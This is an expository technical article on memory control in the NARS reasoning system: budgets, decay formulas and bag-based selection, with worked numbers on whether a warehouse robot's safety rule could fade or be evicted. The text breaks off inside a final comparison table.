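# Budgets and forgetting in NARS memory, and whether safety rules can be protected from decay

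## What NARS is and why it has to forget

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a design for a general-purpose reasoning program. The program takes in statements, questions and goals as they arrive, draws conclusions from them and, if it controls a machine, acts on some of those conclusions. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has worked on it for more than three decades. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a technical report from 1993, a doctoral thesis from 1995 and a second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* from 2025.

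"Non-axiomatic" means that any belief in the system can be revised. A belief in NARS rests on the evidence so far, so later evidence can weaken it, unlike an axiom in ordinary logic, which stays true whatever happens later. The design consists of a formal language (Narsese), a logic (NAL, for Non-Axiomatic Logic) and a mechanism for memory and control, which handles forgetting. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, Wang, Hammer and Johansson (2022) write that the logic determines which inferences are possible and the control mechanism selects the few that are carried out.

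### The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS researchers call this condition the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. It makes three demands:

- **Finite:** the system works with a constant capacity, meaning a fixed processor speed and a fixed amount of storage.
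- **Real time:** a problem can arrive at any moment, and its solution may lose value the longer it takes.
- **Open:** the system accepts input of any content that Narsese can express, including problems that nobody foresaw and evidence against its own beliefs.

Exhaustive search cannot meet these demands. The course notes *Memory and Control* say that trying everything is the best strategy when resources suffice. Under AIKR they don't, because new questions come in while the system is still busy with old ones, and all of them need early answers. Wang, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, concludes that the system usually lacks the resources to consult all the knowledge relevant to a question. *A General Theory of Intelligence* accordingly sets a lower standard for a good answer, requiring only the best solution relative to the knowledge and resources available at the time.

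Permanent storage fails for an even simpler reason. Input keeps coming, and the system adds to it with conclusions of its own. Suppose a memory has room for 10,000 items and gains one new item per cycle. It is full after 10,000 cycles, and from then on every arrival costs an item that was already there. Doubling the memory postpones the first loss by another 10,000 cycles and changes nothing else. (Real inflow is less regular, since some conclusions merge with beliefs already in store.)

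Hammer and Lofthouse, in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, treat AIKR as the test of whether a system counts as a NARS. They infer from it that each inference step must take roughly constant time and that the system must forget to stay within its memory limits. Later versions of NARS would therefore have to forget too. Whether a NARS could still keep a few chosen things is an open question, since finite memory alone doesn't prevent it.

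### Sentences, tasks and concepts

The smallest unit of Narsese is a term, which can be a plain word such as *robin* or *bird*. The simplest statement joins two terms. For example, "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. Other connectives express similarity, "if–then" and "if and only if". Narsese also has operations, which are events, such as opening a door, that the system can cause by running code. The logic has nine levels. *DriftScript* (2026), a paper on a programming language for NARS agents, describes levels 1 to 6 as covering categories, compound terms and general if–then statements, levels 7 and 8 as adding time, procedures and goals, and level 9 as adding self-monitoring.

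A Narsese sentence is a judgment, a question or a goal. The documentation of the OpenNARS project defines each by what the system does with it:

| Sentence | Example in plain words | What processing it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment | "A robin is a bird." | Accept it as a belief, derive new beliefs and revise old ones |
| Question | "Is a robin a bird?" | Find the best answer that current beliefs allow |
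| Goal | "Let the door be open!" | Carry out operations that bring it about |

A task is a sentence that the system is currently working on. A belief is a judgment that the system has accepted and can use as a premise. A new judgment starts as a task and may produce a belief. *Memory and Control* describes tasks as active and beliefs as passive. This matters for safety rules because a prohibition that exists only as a belief does nothing until the control mechanism pairs it with a task.

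NARS stores tasks and beliefs in units called concepts. Each concept is named by a term and holds the tasks and beliefs that contain that term. For example, "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" both belong to the concept *bird*. NAL's typical rules need two premises with a term in common, so the system can look for both premises inside one concept instead of searching all of memory.

### Truth-values and desire-values

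Each judgment carries a truth-value, a pair of numbers that summarises the evidence for it. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives the standard definitions:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, w is the total amount of evidence, positive and negative, and k is a constant, usually 1. The frequency f is the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence c measures how much evidence there is, and so how stable the frequency would be if more evidence came in.

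A judgment entered without numbers gets the default truth-value, which Wang and his co-authors give as frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to w = 9, so the system treats the statement as if nine units of evidence supported it and none opposed it. One unit of contrary evidence would leave w⁺ at 9 and raise w to 10, so the frequency would fall to 0.9 while the confidence rose to 10/11, or about 0.91. The belief would be less favourable but rest on more evidence. A hundred units of evidence give a confidence of about 0.990, a thousand give about 0.999, and no finite amount gives 1.

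Goals have a desire-value instead, which uses the same pair of numbers to measure how much an event contributes to what the system is trying to achieve. Xu formally defines it as the truth-value of the statement "if this event, then the desired state", where the desired state represents all the system's current goals together.

Priority, which is separate from both pairs of numbers, determines an item's current claim on processing time. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says a belief's priority should reflect its confidence as well as its relevance to active tasks. But a belief with a confidence of 0.99 can still have a low priority, and the system will then seldom use it, so forgetting a rule is different from ceasing to believe it.

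### One working cycle

NARS runs by repeating one short cycle. In the classic design it goes as follows, with the birds as an example:

1. **Choose a concept.** The program draws one at random, and a higher priority means a better chance. Say it draws *bird*.
2. **Choose a task and a belief in that concept**, again by weighted chance. The task is the new judgment "robin → bird" and the belief is "bird → animal", both with the default truth-value.
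3. **Apply a rule.** The position of the shared term fits deduction, which yields "robin → animal". Its frequency is the product of the two frequencies, 1. Its confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences, 0.81. Each further deduction from premises like these costs more confidence.
4. **Store the results.** The conclusion becomes a new task and goes to the concepts *robin* and *animal*. If it answers a user's question better than any earlier result did, the program reports it.
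5. **Adjust the budgets.** The program updates the numbers that govern how much attention the chosen concept, task and belief will get from now on. In OpenNARS the budget of an item consists of its priority, its durability (how slowly the priority fades) and its quality (its long-term worth).

ONA, the newer of the two implementations described below, uses ranked queues instead of the random draw, but it also works in small steps on a few items at a time.

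Priority is relative. In Wang's example, a task with priority 0.4 gets all the processing time if it is alone in the system, but only a third if it shares the system with a task of priority 0.8. An engineer can therefore learn very little from a safety rule's priority without knowing what else is in memory. The rule can lose most of its processing time just because the system has become busier, even if its priority stays the same.

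A task ends when it loses the competition for resources, not when the system has solved it, and Wang accepts that a question may drop out before the system has found any answer. Subquestions derived from it can still receive processing time after the question itself is gone. Since every step depends on chance and on whatever else is in memory, Wang, Li and Hammer describe the overall process as usually neither predictable nor accurately repeatable. This makes safety rules hard to test, because the system may apply a rule correctly in one run and overlook it in the next.

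### Relative and absolute forgetting

NARS has two kinds of forgetting. In relative forgetting, an item loses priority, so the system chooses it less often, but it stays in memory and can regain priority. In absolute forgetting, the system removes the item to make room. Hammer and Lofthouse describe relative forgetting as ranking items for selection, a form of attention, and absolute forgetting as eviction.

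The published descriptions differ slightly on when removal happens. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the system removes the lowest-priority tasks when space runs short. Wang, Li and Hammer also describe removing beliefs and tasks whose priority is below a threshold. The difference matters a lot for a rule in an idle system. Such a system loses nothing if removal waits for a shortage of space, but with a fixed threshold it could lose the rule through decay alone.

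A hypothetical warehouse robot running on NARS illustrates the risk. At the start, its operators give it one safety rule, that it must not drive while a person is in the aisle. The robot then fetches parcels, and a person appears in its aisle about once every 50,000 cycles. That can be a short time. An example command in the README of ONA, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *OpenNARS for Applications* page, sets the cycle to 10 milliseconds, and at that pace 50,000 cycles last a little over eight minutes. During those eight minutes the robot doesn't need the rule, while parcels, shelves and routes keep adding new tasks to memory.

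If the rule has undergone only relative forgetting, the robot still has it when the person appears. But the next cycles may go to parcels, and the robot may drive on before the control mechanism selects the rule. NARS partly counters this delay by raising the priority of a concept, at least for a while, when a new task enters it. The sight of a person should therefore draw processing time to the concept *person* and whatever is stored there. Whether that happens fast enough depends on what else is competing for processing time.

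After absolute forgetting, the rule is no longer in memory, so nothing can draw attention to it. If the concept is gone too, the system creates a new one when the person appears, but without the rule. Xu points out that in NAL a statement outside memory is unknown, with confidence 0, rather than false, so the robot has not come to believe that driving is harmless. But it still has a goal to deliver parcels, which gives it a reason to drive, and it no longer has a reason not to.

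The case is hard because the rule is rarely useful but very important. *Memory and Control* names four main influences on an item's priority: the circumstances of its creation, its intrinsic quality, its performance record and its relevance to the current context. A rule about a rare event does badly on the last two nearly all the time. The list does not separately include the size of the harm a rule prevents. Wang, Li and Hammer describe a preliminary mechanism for emotion that comes closest to covering this. Concepts with extreme desire-values receive more resources, and the system takes those values into account when it judges how long to store an item. Something like this might help the warehouse rule, provided the system attaches a strong desire-value to the right concept.

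### OpenNARS and ONA

How quickly the rule fades and what displaces it depend on the version of NARS. Wang, Hammer and Johansson count around 50 versions, written in several programming languages. Two of them have enough published detail on memory to examine closely.

OpenNARS is the open-source implementation in Java. Wang's *Implementations and Demonstrations* dates the start of the open-source project to January 2008. OpenNARS follows the classic design, with budgets and probabilistic containers called bags. Since a newer related system appeared, people sometimes call it "OpenNARS for Research". Development of the main code seems to have stopped. The ecosyste.ms page *OpenNARS for Research 3.0+*, with data from November 2025, shows the last change to the repository on 31 March 2021.

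ONA, short for OpenNARS for Applications, is a C program that Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse presented in 2020. Its developers wrote it from scratch instead of branching it from the OpenNARS code. They report using it with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in a system that assists first responders, trying it for traffic surveillance with Cisco, and running initial experiments on autonomous robots, so the warehouse is a plausible setting. The OpenNARS project's release notes for ONA version 0.9.3, last updated in April 2025, mention further robot work in progress, and GitHub recorded an update to the repository on 30 May 2025.

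Researchers are still using ONA in 2026. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a benchmark for reasoning in language that runs its symbolic programs on ONA and keeps an example only if the result matches the expected label. Researchers are also still developing the theory. The project held a *NARS Workshop* (2025) in Reykjavík that August, and Xu argued in a July 2026 paper that NAL has so far lacked a clear way to express that the system should avoid something, which is what the warehouse rule has to express.

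## Priority, durability and quality in OpenNARS

The three numbers in an OpenNARS budget each lie between 0 and 1. *Class BudgetValue*, a page of the code documentation for an older Java version, defines them as follows:

- Priority (p) is the item's current share of processing time, relative to other items.
- Durability (d) is the percentage of its priority that the item keeps over a constant period.
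- Quality (q) is an overall evaluation of the item, independent of context.

Priority and durability go back to Wang's 1995 thesis, and quality came later. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) connect priority with the short-term context, durability with the longer history, and quality with the innate features of the item. They concede that one or two numbers could serve the same purpose, but find three easier to calculate and adjust, at least for now.

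The warehouse robot might have these three items in memory (the budgets are invented):

| Item | p | d | q | Total budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A parcel is slipping off the fork | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Count the stock on shelf 12 by tonight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| The fire exits are at the north end | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

The parcel is urgent, but only for a few seconds, because by then it will either be safe or have fallen. The stock count can wait, but the robot shouldn't forget it before the evening. The fire exits are worth knowing about for as long as the robot works in the building, even if it doesn't need that knowledge now.

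The last column uses a formula that Wang and colleagues suggest for comparing budgets, t = d(p + q)/2. It is the area of a trapezoid with p and q as its parallel sides and d as its height. The parcel has the highest priority and the smallest total, so priority alone says little about how an item will fare over a longer stretch. (The total doesn't measure the time that the system will actually spend on an item, since that also depends on when the item leaves memory.)

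A safety rule can have several priorities at once. In the 3.1.0 design, a task lies outside the concepts, and every concept that can process it holds a task-link to it. Term-links connect concepts and lead to the beliefs stored in them. Each task, concept and link has its own budget. A task-link starts with the budget of its task, but the two budgets diverge because the link competes inside one concept and the task competes in the whole system. A rule about people in aisles could therefore rank high in the concept *aisle* and low in the concept *person*. A belief has a rank among other beliefs with the same content rather than a full budget, and the system mostly finds it through a term-link.

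### Budget and truth

Priority, durability and quality do not measure the evidence for a sentence. According to OpenNARS notes included in *narust-158 0.3.1*, a Rust reimplementation of OpenNARS 1.5.8, the program works out each conclusion's content, then its truth-value, then its budget, with separate sets of functions for the truth-value and the budget.

A belief can have a high priority even if it is doubtful, or a low one even if it is nearly certain. For example, the robot may spend most of its time on a suspicion, held with a confidence of 0.3, that somebody has left a pallet in aisle 4.

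Truth does have some influence on the budget, through quality. *Class BudgetFunctions*, the documentation page for the code that calculates budgets, lists a function that derives the quality of a judgment from its truth-value. Confidence counts most, and a judgment close to a clear yes or no gets some preference. In the 3.1.0 design, a measure called sharpness captures the same preference. With frequency f and confidence c, it is

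e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

sharpness = 2 × |e − 0.5| = c × |2f − 1|

Here e is the expectation, an estimate of the future frequency. A judgment with the default truth-value (frequency 1, confidence 0.9) has a sharpness of 0.9. A denial with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9 has the same sharpness, so storing a rule in negative form does not reduce its sharpness. A judgment with a frequency of 0.5 has a sharpness of 0 even at a confidence of 0.99, because evenly split evidence favors neither side, however much of it there is.

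Certainty can therefore raise an item's quality, and quality limits how far priority decays. It can't keep priority high.

### The forgetting function

*Class BudgetFunctions* describes how priority decays in a comment. After a constant time, priority p should become d × p. An item is accessed c × p times in that period (c is a constant here, not confidence), so each access should multiply p − q by d^(1/(c × p)). The function takes the budget, a forgetting rate and a "relative threshold".

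The comment leaves some room for interpretation, and the following formula is one reading of it, unchecked against the code in BudgetFunctions.java:

F = r × q

p′ = F + (p − F) × d^(1/(H × (p − F)))

The floor F is the quality q scaled down by the relative threshold r. H is the forgetting rate, and p′ is the priority p after one access. The formula applies while p is above F, and it shrinks only the part of p above F.

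With H = 10, r = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the floor F is 0.24. A goal with priority 0.9 and durability 0.9 starts 0.66 above the floor. The exponent is 1/6.6, or about 0.152, and the durability raised to that power is about 0.984. The new priority is 0.24 + 0.66 × 0.984, or about 0.890. A judgment with priority 0.8 and durability 0.5 starts 0.56 above the floor, and the same steps give a new priority of about 0.735.

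If nothing else changes their budgets, repeated accesses lead to these values:

| Accesses | Goal (d = 0.9) | Judgment (d = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.890 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 0.796 | 0.242 |
| 20 | 0.691 | 0.240 |
| 40 | 0.484 | 0.240 |
| 60 | 0.282 | 0.240 |
| 70 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The judgment is practically at its floor after 10 accesses, and the goal reaches its floor after about 65. The decline per access is nearly linear for most of the way, because each access removes roughly −ln(d)/H whatever the current priority, which is about 0.011 for the goal and 0.069 for the judgment. Over time, the decline is roughly exponential, as Wang and colleagues want, because high-priority items come up more often and so lose more priority per minute.

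According to the comment, H is the number of accesses after which a priority of 1 falls to d. With a floor of 0 and H = 10, the formula lowers a priority of 1 to about 0.895 after ten accesses if d is 0.9, which is close to d. If d is 0.5, the result is about 0.34, which is well below d. The comment's description of H is therefore a rule of thumb for durable items.

How far priority falls over repeated accesses depends on whether the exponent contains the whole priority or only the part above the floor. If it contains the whole priority, the first access takes the goal to 0.892 and the judgment to 0.754, which differs little from the result of the formula above. After ten accesses, though, the judgment would still be at about 0.41, compared with 0.24 under that formula. Anyone who needs to know how long a particular rule stays prominent has to check the code of the version in use.

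Quality determines the floor to which an item's priority decays, but doesn't affect its starting priority. With r = 0.3, an item of quality 0.1 sinks to 0.03 and an item of quality 1 sinks to 0.3, the highest floor this setting allows. Wang and colleagues use 0.1 for the corresponding parameter in their example, which would put the floor of an item with quality 0.8 at 0.08. The floor protects an item only against decay. A full container still removes the item with the lowest priority, so an item that has decayed to a low floor is a likely candidate for removal.

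### Decay by the clock and decay by access

Wang's textbook, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes priority as decaying over time, and a task as losing value the longer it exists. The older Java version lowers an item's priority after using it. An unused item would therefore lose priority under the textbook's description but keep it in the Java version.

OpenNARS 3 also decays items when it accesses them, at least in its published design. Wang and colleagues write that changing every item in every cycle would take too much computation, so the system adjusts an item's priority when it puts the item back after processing. They call this "lazy forgetting" and admit that it only roughly approximates the continuous forgetting they would prefer. In a footnote, they sketch a variant in which all items in a container decay together, but their stored numbers stay the same until the system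 next evaluates them.

The formula in the 3.1.0 design also differs slightly from the one in the older comment. It decays the whole priority until it reaches the quality-based level, whereas the older comment subtracts that level before applying decay. The design includes that subtraction only as an alternative in a footnote. With the older comment's exponent, the new formula would bring the priority of the judgment above to 0.24 on the ninth access instead of about the tenth.

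Lazy forgetting makes a concept's decay depend on the size of memory. Suppose that the system draws one concept per cycle, and that the concept holding the warehouse rule has an average priority. In a memory of 1,000 concepts, it is drawn about 50 times in 50,000 cycles, which is more than enough to bring its priority down to the floor if it has the budget of the judgment above. In a memory of 80,000 concepts, it is drawn less than once on average, so it barely decays. Its stored priority then reflects the situation when the system last used it, possibly a long time ago.

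The rate of decay isn't fixed either. Wang and colleagues want a separate forgetting parameter, H, for each type of container, and they allow the system to change it at run time, even for a single container, if too many items cluster at high or low priorities. An engineer who calculates a rule's decay before deployment may find that the robot has since changed H.

### Where a budget starts

An input sentence can arrive with a budget chosen by the user. Otherwise the system uses a default for that type of sentence. *Class Parameters*, another page of the older documentation, lists separate defaults for judgments, goals and questions without giving their values. One set of values appears in Wang, Hammer and Miles (2012), *Non-Axiomatic Logic in Prolog*, a port of the logic to the programming language Prolog:

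| Input | Default priority | Default durability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Goal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Question | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Question about a desire-value | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The goal and the judgment in the worked example use these numbers. They belong to one configuration, and a given release of OpenNARS may use different ones, which can be checked in its repository. The general pattern is safer to rely on, since Wang and colleagues also write that goals and questions usually get larger budgets than judgments. A safety rule entered as a judgment therefore probably starts with a smaller budget and fades much faster than the same concern entered as a goal.

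The port also sets r to 0.3 and the forgetting rates to 2 for concepts, 4 for task-links and 10 for term-links. If these rates are multiples of its "duration" setting, which is 5 cycles, then H is 10 for concepts, 20 for task-links and 50 for term-links. The judgment that reaches its floor after about 10 accesses with H = 10 would reach it after about 18 with H = 20 and about 43 with H = 50. The path to a belief would thus fade more slowly than the concept where it starts.

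A user can set a task's initial budget, but according to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the system changes the values so many times that it effectively determines how many resources the task gets. In the 3.1.0 design, the first change comes before the task reaches memory. The system may average the task's priority with that of the corresponding concept, then multiply the result by a factor that reflects the system's overall state. For example, if a user enters a warning with priority 1.0 about a concept with priority 0.2, and both count equally, the warning's priority drops to 0.6 before the multiplication.

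The factor combines four values, which measure how satisfied, alert, idle and physically well the system is. They combine by *or*, which in NARS means

or(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

If any of the four values is 1, the factor is 1 and the warning stays at 0.6. If all four are 0.3, the factor is about 0.76 and the warning falls to about 0.46. A robot in trouble would therefore give new input, which might include a message about the trouble, less weight relative to the tasks already in memory.

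The system derives most of its tasks itself. The 3.1.0 design calculates a derived task's priority and durability by multiplying the values of its parent task and belief, then applying a factor for the type of inference. A default goal combined with a belief of priority 0.8 and durability 0.5 gives a priority of 0.72 and a durability of 0.45 before that factor. The Prolog port has two settings called "leaks", both 0.4. If they multiply the result, as their names suggest, the derived goal starts with a priority of 0.288 and a durability of 0.18. One more derivation with a similar belief would leave a priority of about 0.09. If the robot derives the goal of stopping at the aisle from the goal of keeping people unharmed, the stopping goal, which would apply the brake, starts with far less priority than the general one.

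A derived task has higher quality when its conclusion is simpler or better supported. *Class Parameters* also lists a minimum budget for accepting a task, which the Prolog port sets to 0.01.

A new concept takes its priority and durability from the task that introduced it, or from a compound if the system created the concept's term to stand for that compound. Its quality is the simplicity of its term, m^(−z), where m is the number of basic terms inside it and z is a system parameter. With z = 0.5, the single word *aisle* has a quality of 1, and a statement made of four basic terms, roughly the size of the warehouse rule, has a quality of 0.5. With r = 0.3, their floors are 0.3 and 0.15. Precise safety rules tend to be long because they include conditions and exceptions, so they start with lower quality. The sharpness or quality of the beliefs that contribute to the concept's meaning can later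 offset some of this disadvantage.

### What changes a budget afterwards

Decay only lowers priority. The 3.1.0 design also contains several rules that raise it, and one that can cut it sharply in a single step:

| Event | Change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A duplicate of an item arrives in its container | p and d combine with the newcomer's by *or*; q takes the larger value | 0.8 and 0.5, twice, become 0.96 and 0.75 |
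| A concept receives a new link with priority p′ | p becomes or(p, p′) | 0.24 and 0.8 give 0.848 |
| A judgment solves a waiting goal or question to degree h | The judgment's p becomes or(p, h) | 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.98 |
| A belief proves useful, with reward R | The q of its term-link becomes or(q, R) | 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.65 |
| A task reaches achieving level h | p becomes p × (1 − h) | 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.09 |

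Merging duplicates raises durability as well as priority, so the merged judgment decays more slowly. With the earlier settings (H = 10 and q = 0.8), it would need about 27 accesses to reach its floor, compared with about 10 for a single copy. According to the textbook, repeated derivation of a task shows a constant drive to solve it.

Each term names only one concept, so concepts never merge in this way and instead regain priority through activation. When a person appears in the warehouse, the system links the concept *person* to the new judgment, and the concept's priority rises from its floor of 0.24 to 0.848. This assumes that the link carries the judgment's full priority of 0.8, as it does in the 3.1.0 design. The older Java version has a function that distributes a task's budget among its links. If only 0.4 reached *person*, the concept would rise to 0.544. Activation raises the priority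 of the concept as a whole, so the system still has to pick the right task and belief inside it.

A concept's durability also changes, to a weighted average of its old value and the incoming link's durability, so a steady stream of short-lived input makes the concept fade faster.

Wang and colleagues would also let a concept's emotional value influence its activation. They are certain that concepts associated with positive emotions would become active, but leave open whether the system should activate or suppress those with negative associations. The negative case is probably more important for a safety rule, because the concept of a person in front of a moving robot should be unpleasant to the system, and suppressing it would be dangerous.

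The fourth row of the table shows one of the few ways in which experience raises quality, and with it the floor. Designers can set the reward R to either the priority of the task that the belief helped to derive or the achieving level of the task that the system was processing. Either way, the belief has to take part in inference before its link can receive a reward. In a quiet month the link to the warehouse rule receives none, while the links to beliefs about parcels and shelves receive rewards every few cycles. For term-links, quality therefore becomes partly a record of past use, although it was supposed to measure lasting worth regardless of context.

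Revision, which merges evidence from two judgments with the same content, also lowers priorities. According to *Class BudgetFunctions*, the program evaluates the result and then reduces the priority of the premises. This makes sense because the new judgment carries their combined evidence.

All these rules are provisional. *Memory and Control* says the control functions still need testing and tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that no formula can be optimal for an unknown future, so they settle for rules that follow the principles of NARS and balance the relevant factors.

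### The cut after a solution

The achieving level h, in the last row of the table, measures how far the system has progressed on a task. For a plain question such as "Is a robin a bird?", h is the confidence of the best answer so far. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 cuts the question's priority from 0.9 to 0.09 in one step, whereas decay with a durability of 0.9 would have lowered it by only about 0.01. Since confidence never reaches 1, this cut can't reduce the priority to 0, and the system can keep looking for a better answer with the priority that remains.

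For goals, Wang and colleagues describe h as the extent to which the desired statement is already true, but the formula they print is h = |e − e′|, where e is the expectation of the goal's desire-value and e′ is that of the matching belief. Suppose the robot wants the door open and believes it is open, and both expectations are 0.95. The formula gives h = 0, which would mean the robot had achieved nothing, and the goal would keep its full priority. The intended formula is probably 1 − |e − e′|, which gives h = 1 and reduces the fulfilled goal's priority to 0. That would fit the older Java version, which lowers a problem's priority when it evaluates a solution.

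The same doubt affects judgments, for which h should measure how much of their content the system already knew. If an operator repeats a safety rule as a reminder, the probable formula makes h close to 1, because the robot already knows the rule, and cuts the new task's budget to almost nothing. The printed formula would leave the budget almost unchanged.

The published descriptions also leave unclear how the cut interacts with the floor. In the worked example, a question with quality 0.8 has a floor of 0.24, and the cut lowers its priority to 0.09. The system applies the cut before the ordinary decay, which happens when it puts the item back. Decay then has nothing left to remove, so the question might stay at 0.09. But Wang and colleagues write that with their parameter at 0.1, an item of quality 1 won't have a priority below 0.1. If they mean that as a strict minimum, the system has to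 raise the question back to 0.24, giving it more than two and a half times the processing share it would have at 0.09. The difference would matter even more for a prohibition, because it counts as fulfilled nearly all the time.

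## The bag: how OpenNARS chooses and discards items

The processing time an item gets from a priority of 0.09 or 0.24 depends on the bag in which it competes. A bag is a container with a fixed number of places, from which the program draws items by weighted random selection. The idea goes back to Wang's 1995 thesis, and the course notes *Memory and Control* call the bag a "probabilistic priority-queue".

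OpenNARS runs many bags at once. One holds all the concepts, and every concept has two more, for its task-links and its term-links. The engineer sets their sizes before compiling the program. The Prolog port by Wang and colleagues uses these:

| Bag | Places | Priority levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 80,000 | 1,000 |
| New tasks waiting to enter memory | 1,000 | 100 |
| Task-links in one concept | 100 | 10 |
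| Term-links in one concept | 100 | 10 |

The link bags are small. The concept *aisle* has 100 places for term-links, which a rule about people in aisles shares with everything else the warehouse robot has stored about aisles.

### What a bag contains

*Class Bag*, a documentation page for the older Java version, describes three main parts:

- A name table leads from an item's key to the item. It is a hash table, which computes where an entry is from its key instead of searching for it. The key of a concept is the name of its term.
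- An item table holds one list of items for each priority level. With ten levels, an item with priority 0.85 belongs in the list for priorities from about 0.8 to 0.9.
- A distributor supplies the order in which the program visits the levels. All bags share it, but each bag keeps its own place in the order.

The order comes from an array of level numbers. According to *Class Distributor*, level N appears N + 1 times, counting from level 0, with the copies spread as evenly as possible. With ten levels, the array has 55 entries, including ten for the top level and one for the bottom. With a thousand levels, it has 500,500.

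### Putting in, taking out, putting back and looking up

To add an item, the program first looks up its key. If the bag already has an item with that key, the program merges the two budgets. Otherwise, it calculates the item's level from its priority, adds the item to that level's list and records the key. If the bag is now over capacity, the program removes one item.

To take out an item, the program reads the next level number from the distributor. It then removes an item from the list at the first non-empty level it reaches. The item stays outside the bag while the program works on it.

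When the program puts the item back, it applies decay and adds the item to the list for its new priority level, which may be lower than before.

Looking up an item by its key doesn't depend on priority or chance. When the robot sees a person, the program can use the name *person* to go straight to the concept, even if the concept's priority is close to 0 and it would be slow to come up in the draw.

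*Package nars.storage*, the overview page for this part of the code, states that all bag operations take constant time. A hash table takes about as long to find one key among 80,000 as among 80, and the program can calculate a level directly from a priority. Searching for an occupied level takes at most one pass through the distributor's fixed-length array. Removing an item from a long list takes longer than removing it from a short one, but the bag's fixed capacity limits that time too, so the bag satisfies the real-time demand of AIKR.

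### The chance of being drawn

Ideally, the program selects an item with a probability equal to its share of the total priority in the bag:

P(i) = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 concepts with an average priority of 0.2, for a total of 200. A concept with priority 0.9 has a 0.45% chance (0.9/200) of being chosen in each draw. If the priorities stay the same, choosing it takes about 222 draws on average. A concept with priority 0.09 has one-tenth the chance, so choosing it takes about 2,222 draws on average. At one draw every 10 milliseconds, the average times are about 2.2 seconds and 22 seconds.

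The average number of draws is not enough to judge a rule that has to work on time. After 222 draws, there is still a 37% chance that the program has not drawn the first concept. The program needs about 664 draws for a 95% chance of drawing that concept at least once, and about 6,650 for the concept with priority 0.09. An engineer can run this calculation on a live system, since *Class Bag* lists a method that returns the average priority of the items. Multiplying that average by the number of items gives the total priority.

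These figures cover one bag. To reach a belief stored inside a concept, OpenNARS may have to draw the concept from the concept bag and then make more draws inside the concept.

### Where the levels depart from the ideal rule

The level scheme only approximates this formula, partly because it rounds priorities. In a bag with ten levels, items with priorities 0.01 and 0.09 are both on the bottom level and are treated the same, although the formula would favor the second by nine to one. With 1,000 levels, rounding hardly matters except for priorities very near 0.

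Crowding can matter much more. The distributor determines how often a level gets a visit, regardless of how many items are on it. Take a bag of 100 links, with one link at priority 0.85 and the other 99 at 0.15. If each visit takes out one item, the results are as follows:

| | Link at 0.85 | Each link at 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per draw under the formula | 5.4% | 0.96% |
| Chance per draw with levels | 82% | 0.18% |
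| Average wait under the formula | 18 draws | 105 draws |
| Average wait with levels | 1.2 draws | 545 draws |

The upper level has nine entries in the distributor and the lower level has two, so the single link gets nine of every eleven visits. Its priority would soon decay under so much use, making the visits more even. Until then, each of the 99 links waits about five times as long as the formula implies.

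The Java version seems to correct the problem for part of the range. *Class Bag* mentions a threshold that divides the levels between "level selection" and "item selection", and a counter for the number of items to take out at the current level. Most likely, a visit above the threshold takes out every item on the level in turn, while a visit below it takes out only one. Taking out every item would restore the formula almost exactly. In the example, the link at 0.85 would get 4.3% of the draws.

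But a safety rule that has faded through disuse is probably below the threshold, in a level it shares with many other faded items. Crowding would then make it even harder to reach than its low priority alone would. The Prolog port sets its bag threshold to 1.0. If that number is a fraction of the priority range, every level is below the threshold, and crowding affects the whole bag.

The draw also differs from a lottery because the program follows a fixed, shuffled sequence instead of picking at random. *Package nars.storage* calls the selection probabilistic but says the distribution comes "from a deterministic table". The draw is still probabilistic in the sense that the design needs, because turns follow priority only on average and a low-priority item can come up before a high-priority one. But the gaps between visits to a level are more regular than in a real lottery. If all ten levels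 of a bag have items, the bottom level gets one visit in every 55. A lottery with the same odds would have about a 1 in 40 chance of missing that level for 200 visits in a row.

A fixed sequence also helps with testing. Wang and colleagues want to run OpenNARS 3.1.0 on a single thread at first, so that the same initial memory and the same complete experience always produce the same behavior. A tester who has both could replay the run in which the robot overlooked its rule. The next run would still be unpredictable, because even one extra input can change the draws.

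### Why not a queue or an even lottery?

A strict priority queue always takes the item with the highest priority. Wang and colleagues reject this design because the program rarely finishes with one item before the next needs attention, so low-priority items would get little or no processing.

In a strict queue, decay would not necessarily let low-priority items be chosen. Suppose the warehouse rule has sunk to its floor of 0.24, while a belief about shelves has a floor of 0.3. The queue would never reach the rule as long as that belief stayed in memory. A bag would still select the rule occasionally.

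Those occasional turns also give the system a chance to correct itself. It assigns priorities on the basis of limited knowledge, so some will be wrong, and an item can only prove its worth if the program uses it. Wang and colleagues call this a balance between exploiting what the system knows about an item and exploring what it doesn't know. (ONA does use ranked queues, as part of what Hammer and Lofthouse call a different handling of resource constraints.)

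An even lottery would give every item the same chance. No item would starve, but the system would lose its focus. A lecture by Wang and colleagues rules this out on the ground that random selection is not adaptive. In the bag with 1,000 concepts and a total priority of 200, the average waits would be:

| Method | Item at 0.9 | Item at 0.09 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict queue | Next, if nothing ranks higher | No turn while anything ranks higher |
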